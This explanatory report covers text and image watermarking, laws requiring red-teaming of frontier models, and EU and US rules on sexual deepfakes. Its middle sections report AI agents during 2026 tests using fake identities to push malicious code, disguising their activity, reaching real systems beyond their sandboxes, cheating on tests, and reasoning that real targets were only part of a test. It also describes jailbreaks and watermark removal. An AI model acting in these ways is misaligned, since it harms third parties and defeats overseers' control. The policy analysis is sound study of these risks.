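The engineer Goedecke explains why a company can't reliably identify AI text by checking whether its models would have written it. People often happen to write like Claude, so this check would produce too many false positives, whereas people are very unlikely to reproduce a watermark by accident. Running all of a company's models on every text somebody wanted to check would also be prohibitively expensive.

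### A worked example

An older type of watermark makes the statistics easier to follow. At each step, the key marks a random half of the vocabulary as preferred, and the program leans toward the preferred words. Someone who writes 200 tokens without the key will use a preferred word about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. Suppose that a text contains 130 preferred words. Its distance from the expected number, in standard deviations, is

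*z* = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2.

Unmarked text would score this high less than once in 50,000 times.

Now suppose an editor without the key replaces half of the words. About 65 of the 100 surviving words are preferred, and about 50 of the 100 new ones are preferred by chance. The total is about 115, and *z* falls to about 2.1. Unmarked text scores at least this high about 2% of the time, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 1%, which requires a *z* of about 2.3, would no longer flag the text.

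Real watermarks can fade faster than this, because the scores at each step depend on the preceding tokens, so changing one token also spoils the check on the next few. If a token's check uses the four tokens before it, the check works only when all five are original. Replacing a tenth of the tokens at random leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the checks intact, and replacing a quarter leaves 24%.

### Short, factual and code passages

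In the same example, if a share *h* of *n* tokens are preferred words, *z* equals 2(*h* − ½)√*n*. For a given share, *z* grows with the square root of the length, so a passage must be four times as long to double its *z*. With 65% preferred words, 50 tokens give a *z* of 2.1, which is below the 1% threshold.

The share *h* depends on how much choice the model has in its wording, and it has none when a fact can be stated in only one way. If a factual passage had 52% preferred words instead of 65%, it would need about 3,400 tokens to reach the threshold even half the time. According to Anthropic, computer code usually has to be exact, so most of its signal is in places such as comments. When Claude only proofreads a person's text, it may make too few corrections for the watermark to be detected.

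In OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, textGrain, the mark was harder to detect in shorter passages. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI described its detection rates as "substantially lower" for content that allows less freedom in word choice, such as mathematics. At the Code's threshold of 200 tokens, this watermark therefore goes undetected in about one passage in five, even when the text is unedited and the subject favours detection.

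A company can strengthen the watermark's signal, but this makes the model's answers less varied. Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's technical paper, explained this to Fan (樊, 2026) in the China Science Daily article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". With half of the possible keys, the program raises the chance of "warm" to 70%, and with the other half it lowers it to 30%. Across all keys, each word still appears half the time. But with any one key the choice is more predictable, and some earlier schemes fixed it completely, so the same request produced less varied answers. OpenAI's method measures this loss of variety and keeps it within a set limit.

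So far the companies have found no loss of quality from watermarking. Anthropic reports no effect in its internal tests. Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini models and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between those answers and unwatermarked ones.

### Watermarks in pictures, and signed records

An image has far more room for a watermark. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million colour values, and a program can shift many of them slightly without visibly changing the picture. Developers commonly train two neural networks together, one to make these changes and the other to detect them. During training, they compress, crop and otherwise damage the pictures so that the networks learn to place the signal where it will survive. Google's SynthID watermarks images, audio, video and text, but the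 text version works differently, as described above.

Provenance metadata leaves the picture unchanged. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and IPTC considers it the only technology that fits the Code's requirement for signed metadata. The software that creates a file computes a short digital fingerprint of the content, adds a record of details such as the tool and the time, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate, and the check fails if someone has changed the picture or the record.

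This makes the record hard to forge but also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and converting or re-saving the file can remove it. A watermark is in the pixels themselves, and OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that it may still provide a signal after the metadata is gone. This is why the Code has two layers. Plain text has only the watermark, so if that fails, there is nothing left to check.

### What editing does to the marks

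OpenAI also measured how textGrain withstands editing. Fan reports that the detector found the mark in 92% of unedited 400-token texts. The rate fell to 66% when the testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. Someone revising an AI draft could easily change a quarter of the words without thinking about watermarks. The Code counts word substitution as typical processing that marks should withstand, and on these figures textGrain does not withstand it reliably.

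Heavy editing also makes the remaining flags more likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 texts, with a false-positive rate of 1%, about 17% of the flags were wrong. Suppose that the 500 AI-written texts all carry textGrain's mark and that their writers have replaced a quarter of the words. The detector then flags only 85 of them, along with the same 95 unmarked texts, so more than half of its flags are wrong. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

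OpenAI openly acknowledges these limits in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), which calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Anthropic has disclosed less. In August, The Next Web (2026) noted that Anthropic had published nothing on false positives or false negatives, which a teacher or editor would need to know to decide how much to trust a mark.

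Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, but that replacing every word will. It adds that it is debatable whether a text rewritten so thoroughly is still AI-generated. That is a fair reply if a person did the rewriting, but not if a second AI model did, because the text would still be entirely AI-written. The Next Web judged that a rewrite by a second model would probably erase Claude's watermark.

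Newer schemes detect more in unedited text. The French company Mistral published one on December 2, 2026, the day the duty began to apply to existing systems. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detecting 91–95% of marked 256-token outputs at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in OpenAI's tests. Mistral found that its scheme outperformed textGrain and SynthID-Text with a similar loss of variety. Its comparison also included another new scheme, *TextSeal2* (2026). OpenAI had earlier reported that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tested, including SynthID-Text. Each company ranked its own method first or equal first, which is a good reason to want shared benchmarks, which the Code still lacks.

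The small test by Nemecek and colleagues had more encouraging results for images and video, where the mark survived ordinary edits in 19 of 20 cases. If the 20 cases were independent, that result would be compatible with a true survival rate from about 75% to nearly 100%. The uncertainty is greater because the cases were two edits to each of ten originals.

### Traces and proofs

Content may still be traceable after its mark is removed. An AI system leaves statistical regularities in what it produces, and an edit that destroys a watermark can leave signs of tampering. The Code lets companies add forensic detectors, which look for such traces in content that has lost its marks. These detectors are optional because the Code's drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the article's requirements. For now, they are better suited to giving an investigator a lead than to proving where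 a file came from.

Some developers also offer mathematical proof. Mistral gives two guarantees for its watermark, which have passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The first is that the scheme draws every token with exactly the probability the model gave it. This relies on a common assumption in cryptography, that numbers calculated with the secret key look random to anyone who doesn't have it. The second is an upper limit on the probability that unmarked text would by chance score as high as the text being tested.

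A proven limit on false alarms protects people who wrote their own text. Without such a proof, companies have to establish their error rates by testing under the Code. But a proof that unmarked text rarely triggers the detector does not show how often the detector will catch marked text that has been rewritten.

### Forged marks

A mark can also mislead people about who is responsible for a text. If someone alters a marked text to make it defamatory and the mark survives, the detector will still link the text to the company whose model wrote the original. Puccetti finds that techniques that survive substantial editing are open to this kind of spoofing, while those that prevent it are easy to remove.

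The conflict arises because a watermark robust enough to survive changes to 20 words out of 200 will also survive the insertion of "not" in the sentence that matters most. A digital signature covers the exact text, so adding that one word invalidates it, but anyone can delete the signature. Using both helps honest readers, who can check the signature first, but as Puccetti notes, a forger can still remove the signature, edit the text and leave the watermark in place.

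The Code requires signatories to assess whether their systems can recognize a mark that somebody has copied or tampered with. In the meantime, it is safest to read a positive result narrowly. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* tells users that a mark indicates only that Claude may have processed the content. If a person writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the English version will carry the mark, even though every idea in it is the author's. Nor does a missing mark prove that Claude wasn't used.

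### Open-weight models

All of these methods depend on the program that runs the model, and users of an open-weight model control that program. SynthID-Text and similar methods add the mark as the program chooses each token, so a user can run the model with ordinary random numbers and produce unmarked text. Developers can instead try to train a pattern into the model's parameters, but users can retrain those parameters. Puccetti describes such retraining, which can need relatively little data, as an additional challenge for marking.

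The law's main approach is to make whoever provides the finished system responsible for marking its output. A company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model and offers it in the EU must mark the output, even if the model's developer provided no watermark. The Code encourages model developers to build one in but doesn't require it. It also calls for signatories to forbid users from removing metadata, though for open-source systems a note in the documentation is enough. These rules can work for businesses that authorities can identify, but they won't reach a propagandist who runs a downloaded model privately.

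### Who marked their output, and when

Google led the industry in watermarking before the duty applied. A 2026 newsletter by the commentator mvidmar reports that Google had used SynthID on more than 10 billion pieces of content. Google was also the only company with a text watermark in production, while OpenAI was still withholding its own. Google had also published its text method and, according to InfoQ (2026), released code for others to use.

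The marking of images and audio was already spreading. OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its images in 2024. Rijo reports that the company added SynthID to them in May 2026, and on July 31, two days before the duty took effect, OpenAI announced the same for audio.

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026 and gave compliance with the AI Act as the reason. Claude models launched since August 2 have carried it from launch, and they carry it worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it to Europe. Older models followed over several months, but in the November version of Anthropic's list, four of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, still lacked it on at least some platforms.

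OpenAI followed in October with a narrower plan. It would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU within weeks, but not by default elsewhere. For businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models, the watermark is off by default, though they can switch it on in any country. A European company that overlooks the setting could publish unmarked text from a model whose maker has signed the Code.

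The European Commission lists 95 organizations that have signed the Code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, are not on the list. Both are still bound by Article 50 for any system they provide in the EU, but they would have to justify their methods to the authorities individually.

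Anthropic and OpenAI limit their text detectors to approved organizations, as the Code allows, so most people who receive a suspicious letter cannot yet use them to check whether either company's model wrote it. Anyone can, however, check a supported image for OpenAI's marks or a file for Claude's signed record.

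## Red-teaming in laws on frontier models

Lawmakers want developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to find dangers before release, and they turned first to red-teaming. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 Biden order that also named watermarking, said red-teaming is often done in a controlled environment and together with the developer.

The order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests, but it set no standard for those results. A company could report alarming results and still release the model. The White House nevertheless promised in its fact sheet that these measures "will ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy" before companies make them public, as if testing a model were enough to make it safe.

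### What the laws and bills demand

Later texts differ on who does the testing and who sees the results. None of them makes release depend on passing a defined test.

| Text | Testing | Publication of results | Result needed for release | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers report their red-team tests | No, only to the government | No | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
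| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | No, only to authorities | No fixed level, but providers must mitigate risks | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes, in a government program | No | No, only participation | Went to a Senate committee in September 2025; not law |
| California's SB 53 | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes, in summary | No | In force since January 1, 2026 |
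| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Yes, in summary | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Own framework, plus licensed auditors | Yes | No | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Own framework, plus licensed auditors | Yes, with redactions | No, but the government could suspend a model | In House committees since July 23, 2026 |

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and mitigate the risks. A provider that found a serious fault and ignored it would therefore break the law. But the article doesn't specify how much risk may remain, or how long and how thoroughly providers must test.

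The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, forbid developers who do not take part from releasing advanced models, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described it as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before they reach the market. But developers would only have to participate and hand over whatever the department requests, such as code, training data and the model's parameters, so they could lawfully release a model that did badly on every test.

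The bill also requires tests that "match or exceed anticipated real-world AI jailbreaking techniques", meaning ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Nobody can verify this at the time of the test, because attackers will keep inventing techniques afterwards. In the sponsors' defence, the bill's stated purpose is to supply Congress with data, and the department would have to recommend permanent standards within 360 days, so the program can be read as closer to research than to certification.

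New York came closest to setting a real condition for release. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought it close to California's SB 53. Both laws now rely on transparency, requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model.

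How much this reveals depends on the company. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory, general framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois also requires outside audits, but the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

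### The federal proposals of 2026

Federal interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock, the White House then ordered a voluntary program, under the National Security Agency, to test such abilities before release. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using another Anthropic model, Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. The administration had to use powers designed for another purpose to get the model off the market because no statute connected testing to release.

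Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. It combined California-style transparency with regular assessments by licensed auditors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, in exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and that one safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers. Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate. Under the draft, the government could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings.

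In July the sponsors turned the draft's provisions on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to publish each assessment of catastrophic risk, and its results, by the time they release the model. Each developer would decide what the assessments consist of in a framework it writes itself, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which includes the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

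There is no agreed way to calculate that balance. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly objected that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework relied on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for assessments, a short time to develop a new kind of measurement.

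Still, the bill provides for cases where red-teaming fails, which the earlier texts hardly do. Officials must revoke an assessor's license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. They must also revoke it if advances in technology make the assessor's methods obsolete. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

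Obernolte described his bill in less cautious terms than its text uses. "This legislation will protect Americans from catastrophic risk," he said in a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the plan for outside safety reviews in September. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. If the FRONTIER Act passes, it will override the frontier provisions of California, New York and Illinois law.

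### How a red-team exercise runs

A red-teaming exercise starts with its scope, meaning the harms testers will look for and the version of the model they will use. One team might try to get a finished chatbot to help with a biological weapon. Another might test whether an agent, a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser, can break into a computer network. If one of these tests finds no problems, that is almost no evidence about what the other would find.

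What testers can learn also depends on how much access they have. With the least access, they can only type requests, as any customer can. With the developer's help, they may be able to retrain the model, see its reasoning, or switch off the filters around it. Both kinds of test are needed, with the filters on to measure how well the safeguards hold, and with them off to measure what the model could do if someone got past them.

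The results also depend on who the testers are and how much time they have. A chemist will notice dangerous chemistry that a programmer would miss, and automated attackers can make thousands of attempts while a person makes ten. The testers write up their findings, and the developer decides whether to retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release or accept the risk. In most exercises, nobody outside the developer and the testing organization sees the full report.

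### What a clean result shows

One reproducible example is enough to prove that a failure exists. A series of tests without any failure proves much less, and probability theory can put a figure on how much. If the model fails with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean series, at 95% confidence:

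*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but testers can't tell from these results. They would need about 30 million clean tests to lower the upper limit to one failure in ten million uses.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is plausible for ordinary customers but not for adversaries. An attacker can try again after each refusal. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also share what works. If only one request in a million produces a dangerous answer, a thousand random tests would miss it 99.9% of the time. But once somebody finds that request and posts it online, everyone who copies it may succeed.

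Red-teamers look where failures are likely, so when a skilled team finds none, that is better evidence than passing 1,000 random tests. No formula converts that result into a failure rate, but the team can report how much effort it spent without finding a failure. Lawmakers who want usable evidence could require that figure.

### One name for many kinds of test

Few laws require companies even to describe how much effort they put into red-teaming, and the term itself doesn't convey it. A company that hired specialists for months and one that ran a script over a weekend can both truthfully report that they red-teamed a model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared published exercises and research papers. It found that the exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what the teams tested, what resources they had, and what anyone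 did with the results. It concluded that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater".

Red-teaming results for the same model can change with the tester's access and persistence. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send requests will miss failures that they could find by examining or retraining the model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) let an automated attacker make up to 10,000 attempts at each harmful request. It succeeded on 89% of the requests to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The success rate climbed steadily with the number of attempts, so a tester who stopped early would have reported a much safer model.

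The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring assessors to describe their methods and any limits on their access. Readers could then at least tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one.

Some properties are hard to test even with generous access to a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave given the chance. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls the second kind "still nascent" and a much harder scientific problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four models working as coding assistants on safety research, and cautiously reported "no confirmed instances". Two of the models often refused to engage with the safety work, and a refusal gives no evidence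 of how the model would have behaved if it had accepted. A summary for legislators could easily overstate this result as "the models do not sabotage research".

### A test that reached real people

Testing a model can be dangerous even before its release, as one of UK AISI's tests showed in July 2026. The laws above assume that testing is safe and that the danger begins when a company releases the model. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, which compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks that agents try to break into. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents access to the open internet, partly so they could download tools.

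In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

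The activity ran from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the system. They stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. Nobody had been monitoring the agents live, and AISI concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and an error in some of the instructions led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the error is only part of the explanation.

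A few clean runs are weak evidence that a model rarely takes unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs per model. By the formula above, nine clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 28%, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5. Even this bound is optimistic, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

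The FRONTIER Act probably would not have covered the incident. Its definition of deployment excludes giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation, so the duties that begin at release would not apply. The bill requires reports of critical safety incidents, but its clause on deception concerns models that deceive their own developer, and the model in this incident deceived other people. The incident might count as "loss of control", though the bill's list of definitions doesn't include that term. At least one sponsor has noticed a similar gap. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containment after an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

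### Models that recognize tests

AISI couldn't be certain whether the agent knew that its targets were real. This matters for every law that relies on testing, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably score higher than 0.83.

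A model that recognizes tests may behave well in them because it generally behaves well or because it recognizes that it is being tested. Recognition alone doesn't prove the second explanation, but running more tests, the usual remedy, can't rule it out if the model recognizes those too. The 3/*n* calculation also fails, because it assumes that the failure rate is the same in the test as outside it.

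In July the opposite problem occurred, and the model apparently excused an attack by reasoning that it was in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

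UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model outright that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. A simple misunderstanding therefore seems unlikely to explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Otherwise a developer could dismiss any failure by saying the model knew the situation wasn't real.

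Newer Claude models attacked less often in these recreations, but their outputs more often included a statement that the model was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. An official deciding whether the newer models were safe enough to release would face the same question and could not settle it from the test results alone.

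### Other escapes and the European response

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four accidents similar to the British one, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some records, and the company didn't discover the fourth case, which dated from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

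OpenAI's staff also failed to notice for weeks what their models had done during a cybersecurity test in the spring, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He pointed out that monitoring was absent in every case, though the causes differed: OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by mistake, and AISI had done so on purpose.

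The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported at the time that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The drafters evidently had in mind either laboratory experiments that affect nobody outside or planned trials among the public. An agent that leaves a simulated network and attacks a real company's server fits neither case well. If the Commission proceeds, it may have to argue that a test can become a real-world test by accident, or rely on the general duty in Article 55 to mitigate systemic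 risks.

### Faults that testers found and developers fixed

Red-teaming is still useful, mainly because it regularly finds faults that developers then repair. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, these let an intruder take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI's testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The same month, Anthropic reported rebuilding part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on many kinds of harmful request.

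Even the July incident partly supports this defence. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American, though he agreed that dedicated monitoring should have been running from the start. The test revealed behaviour whose extent nobody had anticipated, and AISI published it within a week of finding it. AISI is now introducing live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and will design future tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

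These precautions are worth taking even with less alarming models. In a separate analysis of cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not cheat more. One attempt might have succeeded against AISI's own systems if they had been less secure.

The repairs in 2025 depended on testers who had far more access than customers have, and on developers who acted on the findings. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate the risks they identify. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department decide when corrective action is compulsory. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the developer a formal report on the risks the testers had found, but would not require the developer to address them.

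## Filters against sexual deepfakes and dangerous instructions

Red-teamers testing a model's safeguards mostly attack its content filters. Two recent laws on sexual deepfakes rely on different kinds of filters. The EU allows general image generators to stay on the market only if they have adequate safeguards against making such pictures, and an American statute requires platforms to search for copies of pictures that victims report. Filters also keep chatbots from helping people build biological weapons or break into computer networks. In June 2026, a US order took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, apparently because somebody had found a way around its filters.

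### Grok and the European ban

The European ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok on the social network X, which Musk also owns, to alter photographs of women, and sometimes of children, so that they appeared undressed or nearly undressed. On January 14, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Far fewer such pictures were appearing on X itself, so the restrictions had some effect there, but in the chatbot they often failed even when users stated openly what they wanted. Rival chatbots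 refused the same or very similar requests, so the technology to block them existed.

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban such systems. The Council, which represents the member states, added a ban in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release.

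The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has applied to these systems since December 2. It covers realistic sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented, and all child sexual abuse material. It bans marketing any system intended to make such material. A general image generator is also illegal if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without "significant technical modification" and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" this.

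The regulation's preamble, which guides courts but creates no duties of its own, suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abusive users and acting on complaints. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The article uses the words "reliably prevent" instead, and neither text gives a figure. A filter that stops 99% of attempts might therefore satisfy the preamble but not the article.

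In other respects this law is more careful than the ones on watermarks. It accounts for failure by requiring providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, including when someone has bypassed the filter. The word "demonstrably" also means that installing a filter is not enough. The digital rights group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had argued for roughly this design in April. It wanted to ban systems that lack reasonable safeguards, but warned that holding providers liable for every conceivable use would cause serious problems.

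The missing figure still matters because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the Commission has drafted guidelines on the ban but is consulting on them until January 8, 2027. For at least the ban's first weeks, companies therefore have to judge for themselves what is adequate. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Euronews (2026) that he did not think policymakers had necessarily underestimated AI's development, but that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty".

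Filters cannot prevent much of the harm. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. That count includes search results for pages that had disappeared or may never have held a picture. But eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and 22 members had pages that displayed their portrait or biography next to a link to an AI tool. Small sites, often offshore, host most of this material, and their operators don't want to filter anything, so authorities have to find the sites and shut them down.

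### Removing copies within 48 hours

The American law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), deals with pictures that somebody has already published. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI forgeries. It also gave platforms that host users' content until May 2026 to set up a complaints procedure. Once a victim sends a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the picture and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement.

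Platforms find copies by matching fingerprints called hashes. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact duplicates of a file. A perceptual hash can also find slightly altered copies. One simple version shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter than its neighbour, so 64 comparisons produce a string of 64 ones and zeros. Resizing or compressing the picture flips only a few of these, so a program can treat two pictures as the same if their strings differ in, say, ten places or fewer.

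If the fingerprint digits of unrelated pictures agreed only as often as coin tosses, about one comparison in 100 million would come this close. A platform that checks ten million uploads a day against 100,000 reported pictures makes a trillion comparisons, which would produce about 10,000 false matches a day. The true number could be higher, because real pictures resemble one another more than coin tosses do. Longer fingerprints or a stricter limit would reduce false matches, but a stricter limit also lets more altered copies through.

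The words "known" and "identical" could limit the duty to exact duplicates, and the act doesn't settle whether a cropped or compressed copy counts as identical. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls "reasonable efforts" ambiguous and advises platforms to consider duplicate detection and hashing. Congress therefore didn't take copy detection for granted and, if anything, required less than it can do.

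The Take It Down Act offers little protection against wrong removals. A platform that removes a picture in good faith because it appears unlawful is not liable if the picture turns out to be lawful, and the act gives the person who posted it no right of appeal. A platform facing a 48-hour deadline therefore has good reason to remove whatever people complain about, and the act provides no way to find out how often those removals are mistakes.

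Matching also can't recognize a picture that nobody has reported. If a harasser generates a new deepfake of the same woman, its fingerprint will match nothing on the list, and she has to find it and report it too. Preventing the picture from being made requires a filter in or around the system that generates it, which the European law demands.

### How the layers fit together

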